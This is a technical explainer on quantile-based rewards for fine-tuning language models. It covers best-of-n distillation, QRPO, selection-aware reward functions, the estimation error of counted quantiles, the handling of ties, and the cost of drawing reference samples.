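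Low values of β can still work, because lowering the probability of bad answers more than that of good ones tends to make better answers outside the data more likely. The best chat results in the paper came from β = 0.0003. But the training loss doesn't control which answers gain probability, and some runs with small β improved quickly and then degraded sharply. The paper advises against small β for a model that has to keep many different abilities.

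The constant is only right if rewards are close to continuous. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, the quantiles are 1 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the true Z is the average of e^10 and e^5, or about 11,087, but the formula gives 2,203. With the wrong constant, QRPO's target probability for the good answer would be ten times its original 0.5, or 5, which is impossible. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value and computing Z as a weighted sum.

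### The identity and the logarithm compared

The log-quantile reward reproduces best-of-n when β = 1/(n−1), so β = 0.1 gives best-of-11. The plain quantile at the same β gives a similar but not identical policy, with a density ratio of e^(10u)/2,203, compared with 11 · u^10 for best-of-11.

| Quantile | Identity, β = 0.1 | Best-of-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
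| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |

Under the identity, the distance from the top of the scale, 1 − u, has an almost exactly exponential distribution with mean β. With β = 0.1, this gives the earlier win rate of 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. The earlier divergence of 1.30 is the average log density ratio, 0.90/0.1 − log 2,203 = 9.00 − 7.70. Best-of-11 has a win rate of 11/12, or 0.917, and a divergence of log 11 − 10/11 = 1.49.

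Best-of-11 thus wins more often but also moves further from the reference policy, so a fair comparison holds the divergence fixed. With β lowered to 0.083, the identity has the same divergence as best-of-11, 1.49, and a win rate of 0.9170, against 0.9167 for best-of-11. At the divergence of best-of-4, the identity's win rate is 0.804 instead of 0.800, and at the divergence of best-of-2, it is 0.676 instead of 0.667.

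No function of the quantile can give a higher win rate than the identity for the same divergence. This is because the win rate is the average quantile, so maximising the win rate minus β times the divergence is the same problem as training on the plain quantile. In this comparison, the logarithm's win rate is only slightly lower. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n close to the optimal trade-off when individual answers are improbable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that properly tuned best-of-n sampling is statistically and computationally optimal for win rate under mild conditions on the reference policy and the reward model.

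The resemblance also follows directly from Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution with mean λ (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*). Best-of-Poisson multiplies the reference probability of an answer by λ · e^(λ(u−1)). Leaving out the rare case of zero samples, the resulting distribution is exactly the optimal policy for the identity with λ = 1/β. Training on the plain quantile at β = 0.1 therefore distils a best-of-n procedure in which n varies around 10.

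The two functions differ most at low quantiles. Under the identity at β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives a below-median answer about once in 150 requests. Best-of-11, which is the optimal policy under the logarithm at the same β, does so once in 2,048. This difference barely affects the win rate, but the logarithm might be the better choice for a service where an occasional poor answer does serious harm.

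That protection makes the logarithm harder to train on. Its slope at quantile u is 1/u, so moving an answer from quantile 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11. The identity adds 0.1 in both cases. In QRPO's regression at β = 0.1, an answer at quantile 0.05 has a target log-ratio of −7.2 with the identity and −27.6 with the logarithm. The loss squares the errors, so the worst answers dominate it, although the policy already needs to produce almost none of them.

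In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm slightly reduced QRPO's performance. They attribute this to optimisation dynamics, since runs rarely reach the optimal policy. The logarithm's steep slope at low quantiles is a plausible cause, but they did not isolate its effect. The finding may not apply to BOND or variational best-of-n, which use the logarithm with different losses.

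### Agreement between functions as β shrinks

Matrenok and colleagues also argue that the choice among smooth, strictly increasing functions stops mattering when β is small enough, as long as the functions have a finite value and a non-zero slope at u = 1. The identity, the logarithm and e^(tu) with positive t meet these conditions, but the inverse normal does not because it is infinite at u = 1.

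Adding a constant to Φ does not change the optimal policy, because the resulting factor also appears in Z and cancels. Multiplying Φ and β by the same number doesn't change it either, so every function can be rescaled to have a slope of 1 at u = 1. As β falls, the optimal policy concentrates on answers within a distance of about β from u = 1. Over so short a range, every smooth function is approximately linear, and the rescaled functions all have the same slope. The density ratio therefore approaches (1/β) · e^(−(1−u)/β) for each of them.

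Their proof gives the divergence between two such policies as β times a difference in second derivatives, plus smaller terms. That leading term can't be right, because swapping the two functions would make it negative, and a KL divergence is never negative. The policies do converge, but faster than the proof implies. For the identity and the logarithm, the divergence is 0.035 at β = 0.1 and 0.00026 at β = 0.01, so it shrinks roughly as β².

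Two functions of the quantile u give similar policies when their values of β are proportional to their slopes at u = 1. The identity and the logarithm both have slope 1 there, so they can use the same β. The square u² has slope 2 and needs a β twice as large, while √u has slope 1/2 and needs one half as large. The slope of e^(10u) is 10 · e^10, or about 220,000, so switching to it without changing β in effect removes the KL penalty.

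How small β must be depends on how sharply the function bends near the top. For the logarithm, a β of 0.1 is already fairly small. The slope of e^(10u) falls by a factor of 2.7 between quantiles 1 and 0.9, so that function is far from linear over the range that matters at an equivalent β of 0.1. The choice between these two functions still matters at ordinary penalty strengths.

A small β can also come from several rounds of training at a larger one, with each round's policy used as the reference for the next. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds at β give the same optimal policy as one round at β/N if the reward stays fixed. The reward changes, however, if the team remeasures quantiles against the new reference policy after each round. With the log-quantile reward at β = 0.1, two rounds give best-of-21 if the quantiles still refer to the original model. If the team remeasures them,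 the second round selects the best of 11 answers that are each already the best of 11, which gives best-of-121 and moves the policy much further than the nominal β suggests.

### Policies that will themselves be sampled several times

So far the aim has been a policy that gives a good answer in one sample. Some services will instead draw several answers from the trained policy and keep the best, which Balashankar and colleagues call best-of-N use. In what they call worst-of-N use, an attacker trying to jailbreak the policy may draw many answers and keep the most harmful. Here N is the number of samples drawn from the trained policy at deployment, which is separate from the n in the best-of-n procedure that distillation imitates.

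For best-of-N use, their objective is the probability that the best of N answers from the trained policy beats the best of N from the reference policy, minus β · KL(π‖π_ref). The penalty applies to the policy itself rather than the distribution after selection, because the model must remain usable for other tasks in which nobody selects among its answers.

Let F(v) be the share of the trained policy's answers with quantiles of at most v. Its best answer out of N lies below v with probability F(v)^N, and the reference policy's best has density N · v^(N−1). The trained policy therefore wins with probability

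1 − N · ∫₀¹ F(v)^N · v^(N−1) dv.

The right reward for an answer is the rate at which this win rate rises when the policy gives that answer a little more probability. Extra probability at quantile u raises F at every v above u, and differentiating gives

Φ(u) = −N² · ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)^(N−1) · v^(N−1) dv.

The slope of this function is N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1), because improving an answer at quantile u affects the contest only if the other N − 1 answers from the trained policy and N − 1 of the reference policy's answers are all worse. For N = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere and the reward is the identity. For larger N the reward is almost flat over the lower half of the scale and steep near the top.

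F depends on the policy, which depends on Φ, so Balashankar and colleagues solve for them by iteration. They start with a guess for F, compute Φ, find the optimal policy for that Φ, use the policy to update F, and repeat until nothing changes. This calculation doesn't involve the language model. Best-of-N selection depends only on quantiles, so the solution is the same for every reference policy and reward model with continuous rewards, and they only need to solve a toy problem in which the answers are uniform numbers between 0 and 1.

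Any optimum must satisfy the fixed-point condition, but other solutions might satisfy it too. For best-of-N use, there is only one solution. F^N is a convex function of F, so the win rate is concave in the policy, and the penalty makes the whole objective strictly concave. Takakura and colleagues prove similar concavity for a wider family of best-of-N procedures. The worst-of-N win rate is not concave, so the iteration could in principle converge to an inferior solution.

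Solving the equations for N = 4 and β = 1 shows why the simple function e^(10u) does nearly as well. Relative to the worst answer, the fixed point raises the log of the density ratio by 0.10 at quantile 0.7, 0.25 at 0.8, 0.62 at 0.9 and 1.56 at 1. This gain grows by a factor of about 2.5 with each 0.1 increase in quantile, compared with e, or about 2.7, for e^(10u). Choosing β so that the two agree at quantile 1 gives nearly the same policy, each with a divergence of about 0.08. The last column shows the identity function at that divergence.

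| Quantile | Density ratio, fixed point (β = 1) | e^(10u) (β = 14,150) | Identity (β = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 3.76 | 3.81 | 1.89 |

Much of the identity's divergence comes from removing the worst answers, which the later selection would have discarded anyway. The other two functions leave the bottom half almost unchanged and concentrate probability on the very best answers. Their best-of-4 win rate is about 0.69, against 0.64 for the identity. With a single sample, the identity does better, at 0.62 against 0.59 for the fixed point. A function tuned for best-of-4 use is therefore a poor choice for a model that will usually answer once.

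Balashankar and colleagues compared the functions over a range of divergences and found that e^(5u) was almost as good as the fixed point for best-of-2, as was e^(10u) for best-of-4. The identity did worse, and the logarithm worse still. In trained models, e^(5u) also did better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4. Both beat the methods that do not account for later selection, even at N = 32, so t in e^(tu) need not match N exactly.

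Worst-of-N use reverses this pattern. The slope of the reward becomes N² · (1 − F(u))^(N−1) · (1 − u)^(N−1), which is steep at the bottom and flat at the top because an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers rarely keeps a good one. The function −e^(−5u) is close to the fixed point for worst-of-2, and −e^(−10u) is close for worst-of-4. The logarithm is also steepest at the bottom, so it does better here than the identity.

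These functions apply only when selection depends on the quantile under a single reward model and the goal is to maximise a win rate against the reference policy. Takakura and colleagues drop both restrictions by recomputing the reward during training. At each step they draw answers from the current policy, eight per prompt in their experiments, and use them to estimate the derivative of the selection procedure's objective. This estimate replaces the reward in GRPO, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The method also allows one model to serve several selectors, such as one that picks the most helpful of four answers and another that picks the most harmless. When the goal is the best-of-N win rate, their derivative reduces to the formula for Φ above.

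*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives a cruder rule from a similar starting point. It multiplies each answer's GRPO advantage by N · q^(N−1), where q is the share of the current policy's answers that score strictly lower. At N = 4, the weight is 2.9 at q = 0.9, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at q = 0.1. The derivation ignores some of the effects that changing one answer's probability has on the others. The rule also measures rank against the current policy rather than the reference policy, so an answer's weight falls as the policy improves, even if its score stays the same.

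## Estimating the quantile and the size of the error

The formulas so far use the true quantile p(y). Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, so a training run has to estimate it from a limited number of reference samples. How much the estimation error matters depends on the function Φ, the penalty strength β and the answer's true quantile.

### Counting reference samples

For each prompt, the engineer draws k answers from the reference policy and scores them with the reward model. For a candidate answer y, c is the number of reference samples that score no higher than y, and the estimate is

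p̂(y) = c/k.

Each reference sample scores no higher than y with probability p, independently of the others, so c follows a binomial distribution with mean kp and variance kp(1−p). The estimate c/k is therefore correct on average, and its variance is p(1−p)/k, as Matrenok and colleagues also derive. For an answer at quantile 0.75 and eight reference samples, the standard deviation is 0.15. The candidate in the running example scored at least as high as six of the eight samples, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its quantile of 0.35 to 0.97. Halving the standard deviation requires four times as many samples.

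The standard deviation of p̂ is largest at the median and shrinks towards both ends of the scale. Near the top, it shrinks more slowly than the distance from the top, 1 − p, so the error grows relative to that distance. At quantile 0.99 with k = 100, the standard deviation is about 0.01, as large as the distance itself, and a hundred samples are barely enough to distinguish an answer in the top 1% from one in the top 0.5%.

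The estimate also changes in steps of 1/k. With the plain quantile as the reward, one step multiplies an answer's target density ratio by e^(1/(kβ)). At β = 0.1, this factor is 3.5 for k = 8 and 1.1 for k = 100. With eight reference samples, an answer at quantile 0.99 gets an estimate of exactly 1 in 92% of draws, and an answer at 0.999 gets it in 99%, so training can hardly distinguish them.

### A bound that covers every answer at once

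The variance describes one answer chosen in advance. A policy in training produces many answers and moves towards those with high rewards, including any whose quantiles are overestimated. Balashankar and colleagues therefore give a bound for all answers to a prompt together, which follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all answers is at most

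√(log(2/δ)/(2k)).

For k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.136. The 95% margin for a single answer at the median is about 0.10, so covering every answer adds only about 0.04. With 16 samples the bound is 0.34, and lowering it to 0.05 takes 738 samples. The bound applies to one prompt at a time and may fail on one prompt in twenty. A bound that held for 10,000 prompts at once with 95% confidence would be 0.25 at k = 100.

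Amini and colleagues tried to measure the error directly. For each of 5,000 prompts, they used a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of scores in M reference samples with the distribution in 600. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and checks whether chance could explain it. It detected a difference on 6.1% of prompts at M = 5, 1.1% at M = 100 and none at M = 250.

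These rates are a poor measure of accuracy. Both sets of samples come from the same policy, so every reported difference is a false alarm, and a test at the 5% level should raise one on about 5% of prompts whatever the value of M. The rates probably fall as M grows because the M samples are among the 600. If they are, the test should in theory give rates of 3.9%, 1.1% and 0.1% at M = 20, 100 and 200, close to the reported 4.0%, 1.1% and 0.06%. The gap sizes are more useful. On prompts with a reported difference, the largest gap averaged 0.33 at M = 20 and 0.17 at M = 100, a little above the theoretical bounds of 0.30 and 0.14.

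### What the logarithm does to the error

Best-of-n distillation needs log p, and the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased. Expanding log p̂ around the true value gives

log p̂ ≈ log p + (p̂ − p)/p − (p̂ − p)²/(2p²).

The middle term averages to zero. The average of (p̂ − p)² is the variance p(1−p)/k, so the last term contributes a bias of about −(1−p)/(2kp). The standard deviation of log p̂ is about √((1−p)/(kp)). Both grow quickly as p approaches zero.

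The expansion also leaves out a worse problem, which is that log p̂ is minus infinity when no reference sample scores as low as the candidate, because the count is then zero. This happens with probability (1−p)^k, which is positive for every p below 1, so the average of log p̂ is minus infinity. The table shows the approximate bias and spread for k = 16.

| True quantile p | log p | Spread of p̂ | Bias of log p̂ | Spread of log p̂ | Chance of a zero count |
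|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.075 | −0.28 | 0.75 | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.125 | −0.031 | 0.25 | 0.0015% |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.075 | −0.0035 | 0.083 | negligible |

At the median and above, 16 samples give a usable estimate of the logarithm. At quantile 0.1, nearly one estimate in five is infinite. Skipping the infinite estimates makes the average of the rest 0.08 too high, because the skipped cases are the ones in which the answer looked worst.

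Amini and colleagues note that the log estimate is biased but consistent, meaning it converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. Their estimator counts only reference samples that score strictly lower than the candidate, so the count is zero when the candidate scores below all of them or ties with the worst.

### Keeping the logarithm finite

The simplest remedy is clamping, which raises any estimate below a floor, such as 1/k, to that floor. Add-one smoothing uses (c+1)/(k+1) instead of c/k, as if the candidate were one of its own reference samples. Some versions divide by k+2, but after taking the logarithm, this subtracts a constant from every reward and so does not change the optimal policy.

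The same adjustment can happen by accident. Matrenok and colleagues point out that reference answers can also serve as training answers. If the code then compares an answer with itself, the answer's estimated quantile rises by (1−p)/k on average. With a single reference sample, every such answer would get a quantile of 1 and the prompt would provide no signal.

A third remedy starts from the series

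log p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − (1−p)³/3 − …

(1−p)^j is the probability that j new reference answers all score higher than y. For any j up to k, an unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of j reference samples in which every sample scores higher than y. If d = k − c reference samples score higher than y, that share is d/k for j = 1 and d(d−1)/(k(k−1)) for j = 2.

Keeping only the first term gives p̂ − 1, so the plain quantile is a one-term approximation to the log-quantile. (The two-sample reward in J-BOND, whose average is −log 16 · (1−p)², is a multiple of the second term.) Keeping all k terms gives a simple sum,

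−(1/(c+1) + 1/(c+2) + … + 1/k).

For the candidate that matched or beat six of eight, this is −(1/7 + 1/8) = −0.27, compared with log 0.75 = −0.29. The only bias comes from the missing terms beyond k, which are tiny unless p is small. A table can hold the k + 1 possible values, so the estimate takes no more compute than the logarithm.

The next table gives the exact bias of each remedy for k = 16 and the value it assigns when the count is zero.

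| Estimate of log p | Bias at p = 0.1 | Bias at p = 0.5 | Bias at p = 0.9 | Value at zero count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping at 1/k | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.004 | −2.77 |
| Add-one smoothing | +0.31 | +0.03 | +0.003 | −2.83 |
| Series with k terms | +0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.38 |

Clamping looks best at p = 0.1 only because two errors cancel there. At p = 0.05 its bias is +0.37, compared with +0.29 for the series. All three estimates are too high for the very worst answers, because none can go as low as log 0.01 = −4.61. This hardly matters for best-of-8. Even at the clamped value of 1/16, the factor p^7 is about four in a billion, so the optimal policy almost never produces such an answer. The series is the most accurate over the upper half of the scale, where the trained policy has nearly all its probability. At p = 0.1, however, its estimates vary somewhat more than clamped ones (a standard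 deviation of 0.65 against 0.50).

### Smoothing across answers and prompts

Other remedies use information from neighbouring answers or prompts. In their summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues fitted a curve of the form −a · e^(−bx), where x is the raw reward, to their estimates of the log-quantile. The curve is finite everywhere and has no steps, so it still separates two answers that both beat every reference sample. But it does this by extrapolating from the raw score, so the method loses its exact invariance to monotone rescaling. Exponentiating the raw rewards, for example, would change the fitted curve and therefore the training rewards.

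Sessa and colleagues trained a second language model to estimate the quantile p(y). They fine-tuned it from the reference policy to predict whether a random reference answer would score no higher than a given answer y. The binary cross-entropy loss they used is lowest on average when the prediction equals p(y), so one reference sample per prompt was enough for training. In a summarisation run with n = 8, the policy trained with this model was about as close to the best-of-n distribution, in both directions of the KL divergence, as one trained with counted quantiles.

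The learned model can generalize from one prompt to similar ones, which counting can't do. Counting errors are independent across prompts, but the model can make the same error on a whole class of prompts, and drawing more reference samples for a single prompt won't reveal this shared error. The loss also doesn't force the predicted quantiles to follow the order of the rewards, so a higher-scoring answer can get a lower predicted quantile.

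### Two versions of the BOND reward

It is unclear whether the main BOND experiments used p̂ or log p̂ as the reward. In the 2024 preprint, Sessa and colleagues derive the log-quantile reward, but they write it as p̂ when describing the practical estimate and as log p̂ in the later section on J-BOND. The 2025 ICLR version also contains both forms.

The two forms lead to different policies at the same β. At β = 1/7, the plain quantile gives a win rate of 0.86 and a divergence of 0.95, compared with 0.89 and 1.20 for the log-quantile. They also behave differently with the 16 reference samples used in those experiments, because only log p̂ has to be adjusted to handle a zero count. It is therefore worth testing both forms when reproducing BOND.

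### How the error grows with n

Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability by a constant times p^(n−1), and raising an estimate to a power magnifies its error. For small errors, the relative error of p̂^(n−1) is about

(n−1) · √((1−p)/(kp)).

For n = 8, k = 16 and p = 0.9, this is 58%. The exact binomial calculation gives 57%. It also gives an average overestimate of 14%, which occurs because raising to the seventh power increases overestimates more than it reduces underestimates. The table gives the approximate relative error for k = 16, both at quantile 0.9 and at n/(n+1), the average quantile of a best-of-n answer. Figures above about 50% are rough.

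| n | Relative error at quantile 0.9 | Relative error at quantile n/(n+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% |
| 8 | 58% | 62% |
| 16 | 125% | 94% |

The last column equals (n−1)/√(nk), or roughly √(n/k), so k must grow in proportion to n to keep the error constant at the quantiles that matter. Amini and colleagues used n = 100 and 200 reference samples for summarisation. With these settings, the relative error for a typical winner would be 70% without their fitted curve.

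The effect of this error on the trained policy depends on whether the run redraws the reference samples. If it draws new ones each time it returns to a prompt, the optimum depends on the average of log p̂, so the random errors average out and only the bias remains, multiplied by n − 1. For n = 8, k = 16 and p = 0.9, with clamping, that bias lowers the answer's density ratio by only about 2.5%. If the run draws the reference samples once and reuses them, that draw's error stays in the rewards throughout training, and a policy that fits its rewards closely will also fit the error.

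Other rewards have a similar problem. With the plain quantile, the error in the log density ratio is the error in p̂ divided by β. For k = 16 and β = 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.75 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. With the log-quantile at the same β, the standard deviation is about 0.83 at p = 0.9 but 7.5 at p = 0.1. The plain quantile is therefore much less noisy for poor answers and about equally noisy for good ones.

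Ousherovitch and Tewari weight each advantage by N · q^(N−1), which contains the same power, and they list severe variance inflation among their method's limitations.

Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason to distil best-of-2 repeatedly instead of starting with a large n. Three rounds of best-of-2, each measured against the policy from the previous round, are equivalent to best-of-8. An answer at quantile 0.9 under the original policy falls to 0.81 after one round and 0.66 after two. The product of the three quantiles is 0.9^7, matching the factor for best-of-8. With 16 new reference samples in each round, the three errors combine to a relative error of about 23%, whereas a single round of best-of-8 with all 48 samples would have an error of 34%. This comparison assumes that each round reaches its target exactly, but a real run adds training errors.

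### Ties and pass/fail rewards

Reward models that output long decimals rarely give two different answers the same score. Ties are common when the reward is a pass/fail check, a grade from 1 to 5 or a rounded score, and the estimators then give different values. Sessa and colleagues and Matrenok and colleagues count a tied reference sample fully, Balashankar and colleagues count it as half, and Amini and colleagues don't count it.

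Counting ties as half gives the probability of winning a comparison when a coin toss settles ties. The reference policy's average is then exactly 0.5 on every prompt, because two answers from the same policy are equally likely to win. Counting ties fully raises the average by half the probability of a tie. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, each has a quantile of 1 with full counting and 0.5 with half counting.

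Pass/fail rewards show how much the handling of ties can matter. Suppose a share s of the reference policy's answers pass. With full counting, a failing answer has quantile 1 − s and a passing one has quantile 1, so the difference is s. With only two values, the quantiles are far from uniform. A pass scores 0.95 higher than a fail on a prompt that the reference policy solves 95% of the time, but only 0.05 higher on one that it solves 5% of the time. With half counting, the two quantiles are (1 − s)/2 and 1 − s/2. The difference is 0.5 on every prompt, so the transform only halves the original reward and shifts it.

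Neither choice reproduces best-of-n when few answers pass. The table compares the share of passing answers under exact best-of-8 with the share under the optimal policy for the log-quantile reward at β = 1/7.

| Reference pass rate | Exact best-of-8 | Log-quantile, ties counted fully | Log-quantile, ties counted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 7% | 89% |
| 20% | 83% | 54% | 99% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.95% |

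Full counting is inaccurate because it leaves out the correction factor C(y), which varies widely here. If the pass rate s is 5% and we treat all passing answers as one tied group, the factor is 6.7 for a pass and 1 for a fail. A team that wants best-of-n with pass/fail rewards can skip the quantile and calculate the target directly, since the best of n answers passes with probability 1 − (1−s)^n.

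Small samples make full counting worse. At a pass rate of 5%, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 reference samples passes. A failing candidate then ties with all 16 and gets a quantile of 1, the same as a passing candidate. The prompt therefore provides no signal just when a pass is most informative. Half counting would give the failing candidate 0.5 and the passing candidate 1.

QRPO's fixed normalising constant also fails for such rewards. The weighted sum that Matrenok and colleagues use instead, with P̂(r_i) as the estimated probability of each possible value r₁, …, r_K, is

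Z ≈ Σ_i P̂(r_i) · exp(Φ(q_i)/β), where q_i is the sum of P̂(r_j) over all r_j ≤ r_i.

With the plain quantile, a pass rate of 5% and β = 0.1, summing over fails and passes gives Z = 0.95 · e^9.5 + 0.05 · e^10, or about 13,800. The target density ratios are 0.97 for a fail and 1.60 for a pass. The continuous constant would give ratios of 6.1 and 10, which would require every answer to become more likely at once.

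The paper's threshold of ten possible values is a crude guide to when this formula is needed. A coding reward equal to the share of tests passed can take dozens of values, so the paper treats it as continuous. But if most answers pass all the tests or none, the reward behaves much like a pass/fail reward. Checking how often two reference answers tie would be safer than counting the possible values.

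### Estimating the normalising constant instead

A regression method such as QRPO could keep the raw reward and estimate Z from reference samples. This would avoid quantile errors, so Matrenok and colleagues compared the noise in the two approaches. For rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they find that the estimate of β · log Z from k samples has a standard deviation of

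(β/√k) · √(e^(σ²/β²) − 1).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, k has to be around e^100 for this to be reasonably small. The paper's figure of 10^40 samples comes from this calculation, although e^100 is closer to 10^43. The quantile's standard deviation is at most 0.5/√k, which is 0.16 for ten samples.

The formula holds only when k is much larger than e^(σ²/β²), so it shows how many samples would be enough but not how large the error is with a realistic number. Answers about ten standard deviations above the mean dominate the average that defines Z, and fewer than one answer in 10^23 scores that high. If the sample contains none of them, the estimate depends almost entirely on the highest score in the sample. For ten samples, β · log Ẑ is about 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the true value is 5. The error is therefore mainly bias, which would make every target log-ratio about 37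 too high. By comparison, the error from estimating a quantile of 0.75 with ten samples averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1.4.

The size of this advantage depends on β relative to the spread of the rewards. When β equals σ = 1, a hundred samples estimate β · log Z with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the raw reward is workable. Real reward models also don't produce normally distributed scores out to ten standard deviations, and estimating Z for a score with a firm upper limit would take far fewer samples than the calculation suggests. Methods such as PPO and GRPO never estimate Z, so the comparison is no reason to prefer quantiles for them. Matrenok and colleagues leave open which approach is less noisy for rewards with only a few possible values.

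## How many reference samples to draw, and from where

More reference samples make a counted quantile more accurate, but the reference policy has to generate a complete answer for each one. Published runs use between one and 200 per prompt. The right number depends on how often a run returns to the same prompt, which model generated the training answers, and how far the policy should move from the reference.

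### Fresh samples and stored samples

In the main BOND experiments, Sessa and colleagues drew 16 new reference samples each time a prompt came up in a batch. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt before training and looked up their scores afterwards. Matrenok and colleagues also stored their reference scores. They used one answer per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback, both chat datasets, and 20 for a set of LeetCode programming problems.

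A stored set requires k generations per prompt, while fresh sampling requires k generations each time training visits a prompt. The total number of visits is the number of training steps times the number of prompts in a batch. A run that makes E passes over its prompts therefore needs E times as many generations with fresh sampling as with a stored set.

Suppose a run has 64,000 prompts and takes 5,000 steps with 128 prompts each. It visits each prompt ten times, for 640,000 visits in total, and generates one policy answer per visit. The table gives the total number of answers under different schemes.

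| Scheme | Reference samples | Total with policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 fresh samples per visit | 10.24 million | 10.88 million |
| 100 stored samples per prompt | 6.40 million | 7.04 million |
| 2 fresh samples per visit | 1.28 million | 1.92 million |
| 16 stored samples per prompt | 1.02 million | 1.66 million |
| 1 fresh sample per visit, to train a quantile predictor | 0.64 million | 1.28 million |
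| 3 stored samples per prompt | 0.19 million | 0.83 million |

When the reference policy is fixed, storing a larger set of samples for each prompt is better than drawing fresh ones at each visit, even though the random errors of fresh samples average out over visits. With the same amount of sampling, a run that draws 16 fresh samples per prompt on each of ten visits could instead store 160 and use all of them at every visit. Fresh sampling makes sense when the reference policy changes during training, because old scores then go out of date.

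If a run makes only one pass over the prompts, storing reference answers doesn't reduce the number that must be generated. QRPO's chat runs made one pass, with at most 764 steps of 128 prompts. They needed about 98,000 reference answers for Magpie-Air and 183,000 for UltraFeedback. Storage still helps with scheduling, because a team can use all its available machines to generate the answers before training starts. Sessa and colleagues describe generation, which produces one token at a time, as the main bottleneck of online RLHF.

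Memory is not a constraint, since even 100 scores for each of 64,000 prompts take up only about 26 megabytes. The text of the answers is also worth keeping, because it can serve as training data and a team that replaces its reward model can rescore the answers without generating new ones. The LeetCode experiment used the same 20 answers per problem, about 53,000 in all, for both training and reference scores.

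### Sampling settings

The quantile formulas assume that the reference samples follow the distribution of the reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues therefore sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, although they used lower temperatures to evaluate the trained models. In early experiments, a lower temperature and a tighter cutoff made the reference scores less diverse and the trained policy worse.

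The samples also have to come from the checkpoint that training starts from. If a team first adds a round of supervised fine-tuning, the earlier samples came from a different model, and their scores are no longer a valid reference for the new one.

Length limits can distort the scores too. The reward model in the QRPO chat experiments read at most 2,048 tokens, so an answer cut off there would not have received a meaningful score. Matrenok and colleagues removed examples whose prompt and answer together exceeded the limit, less than 1% of each chat dataset.

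### Predicting the quantile instead of counting

The quantile model that Sessa and colleagues trained alongside their policy needed one reference sample per visit instead of 16, but the run has to hold and update a second language model and pass every candidate answer through it. That pass is much faster than generating 15 more answers, since the model processes the whole answer at once. Sessa and colleagues also suggest training the quantile model in advance on a fixed set of samples or reusing it in several runs, which could save more, but they report results only for a model trained together with the policy.

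They also mention assuming the scores follow a particular distribution, such as a normal one. An engineer would then need only enough samples to estimate its mean and standard deviation. But in the running example, the outlier at 7.0 would distort both, and the fitted distribution would put the candidate at quantile 0.49 instead of 0.75.

### Sharing scores between prompts

Ousherovitch and Tewari rank answers against the current policy, so they can estimate each rank from the batch the policy just generated, without separate reference samples. Best-of-n distillation instead needs ranks against the reference policy.

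A larger pool would give more precise estimates. With 4,000 past rewards in a rolling buffer, for instance, the standard deviation at the median would be 0.008. If all those rewards belong to one prompt and come from a fixed reference policy, the buffer is just a large stored set. A buffer shared across prompts also requires the reference policy's scores to have the same distribution on every prompt.

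Let F_x(r) be the share of reference answers to prompt x that score at most r. A shared buffer estimates the average of F_x(r) over prompts. This average equals the correct quantile on every prompt only if F_x is the same for all prompts.

Suppose half the prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and the other half have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The shared buffer assigns the median answer a quantile of 0.26 on the first kind of prompt and 0.74 on the second. On the first kind, it assigns an answer at the true quantile 0.99 only 0.81. The buffer preserves the order of answers within each prompt, but it applies the same function of the score to every prompt, so the quantiles are no longer uniform on each prompt and β no longer has the same effect on all of them.

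The two protein experiments by Ousherovitch and Tewari illustrate the difference. In one, a model generates proteins without any input, so all the scores at a given step come from one distribution. In the other, it generates a protein whose hydrophobicity (tendency to repel water) must complement that of an input protein. If some inputs are harder to complement than others, pooling their scores would mix different distributions. Pooling would also mix distributions for the helpfulness reward model that Balashankar and colleagues examined, because the shape of its score distribution varied with the prompt. Subtracting each prompt's mean and dividing by its standard deviation before pooling would help only if the distributions had the same shape.

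A buffer of the policy's own past rewards also lags behind the policy. With 128 new answers per step, a buffer of 4,000 rewards spans about 31 steps. If the policy improves over that time, its latest answers rank higher in the buffer than they would among samples from the current policy.

### QRPO's scaling experiment

Matrenok and colleagues tested whether more reference samples produce a better policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air prompts with different numbers of stored reference scores and several values of β. For each number, they chose the learning rate on a validation set and measured the average reward of the trained model's answers on test prompts. They ran the experiment both with training answers from the reference policy and with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the stronger model that wrote the dataset's answers.

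The test reward rose steadily with the number of reference samples when the training answers came from the reference policy. When they came from the stronger model, one to three samples were enough to get close to the best result. At β = 0.1, training on the reference policy's answers gave the better policy, even with fairly few samples. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers gave the highest reward in the experiment, and the reference policy's answers needed many samples to come close.

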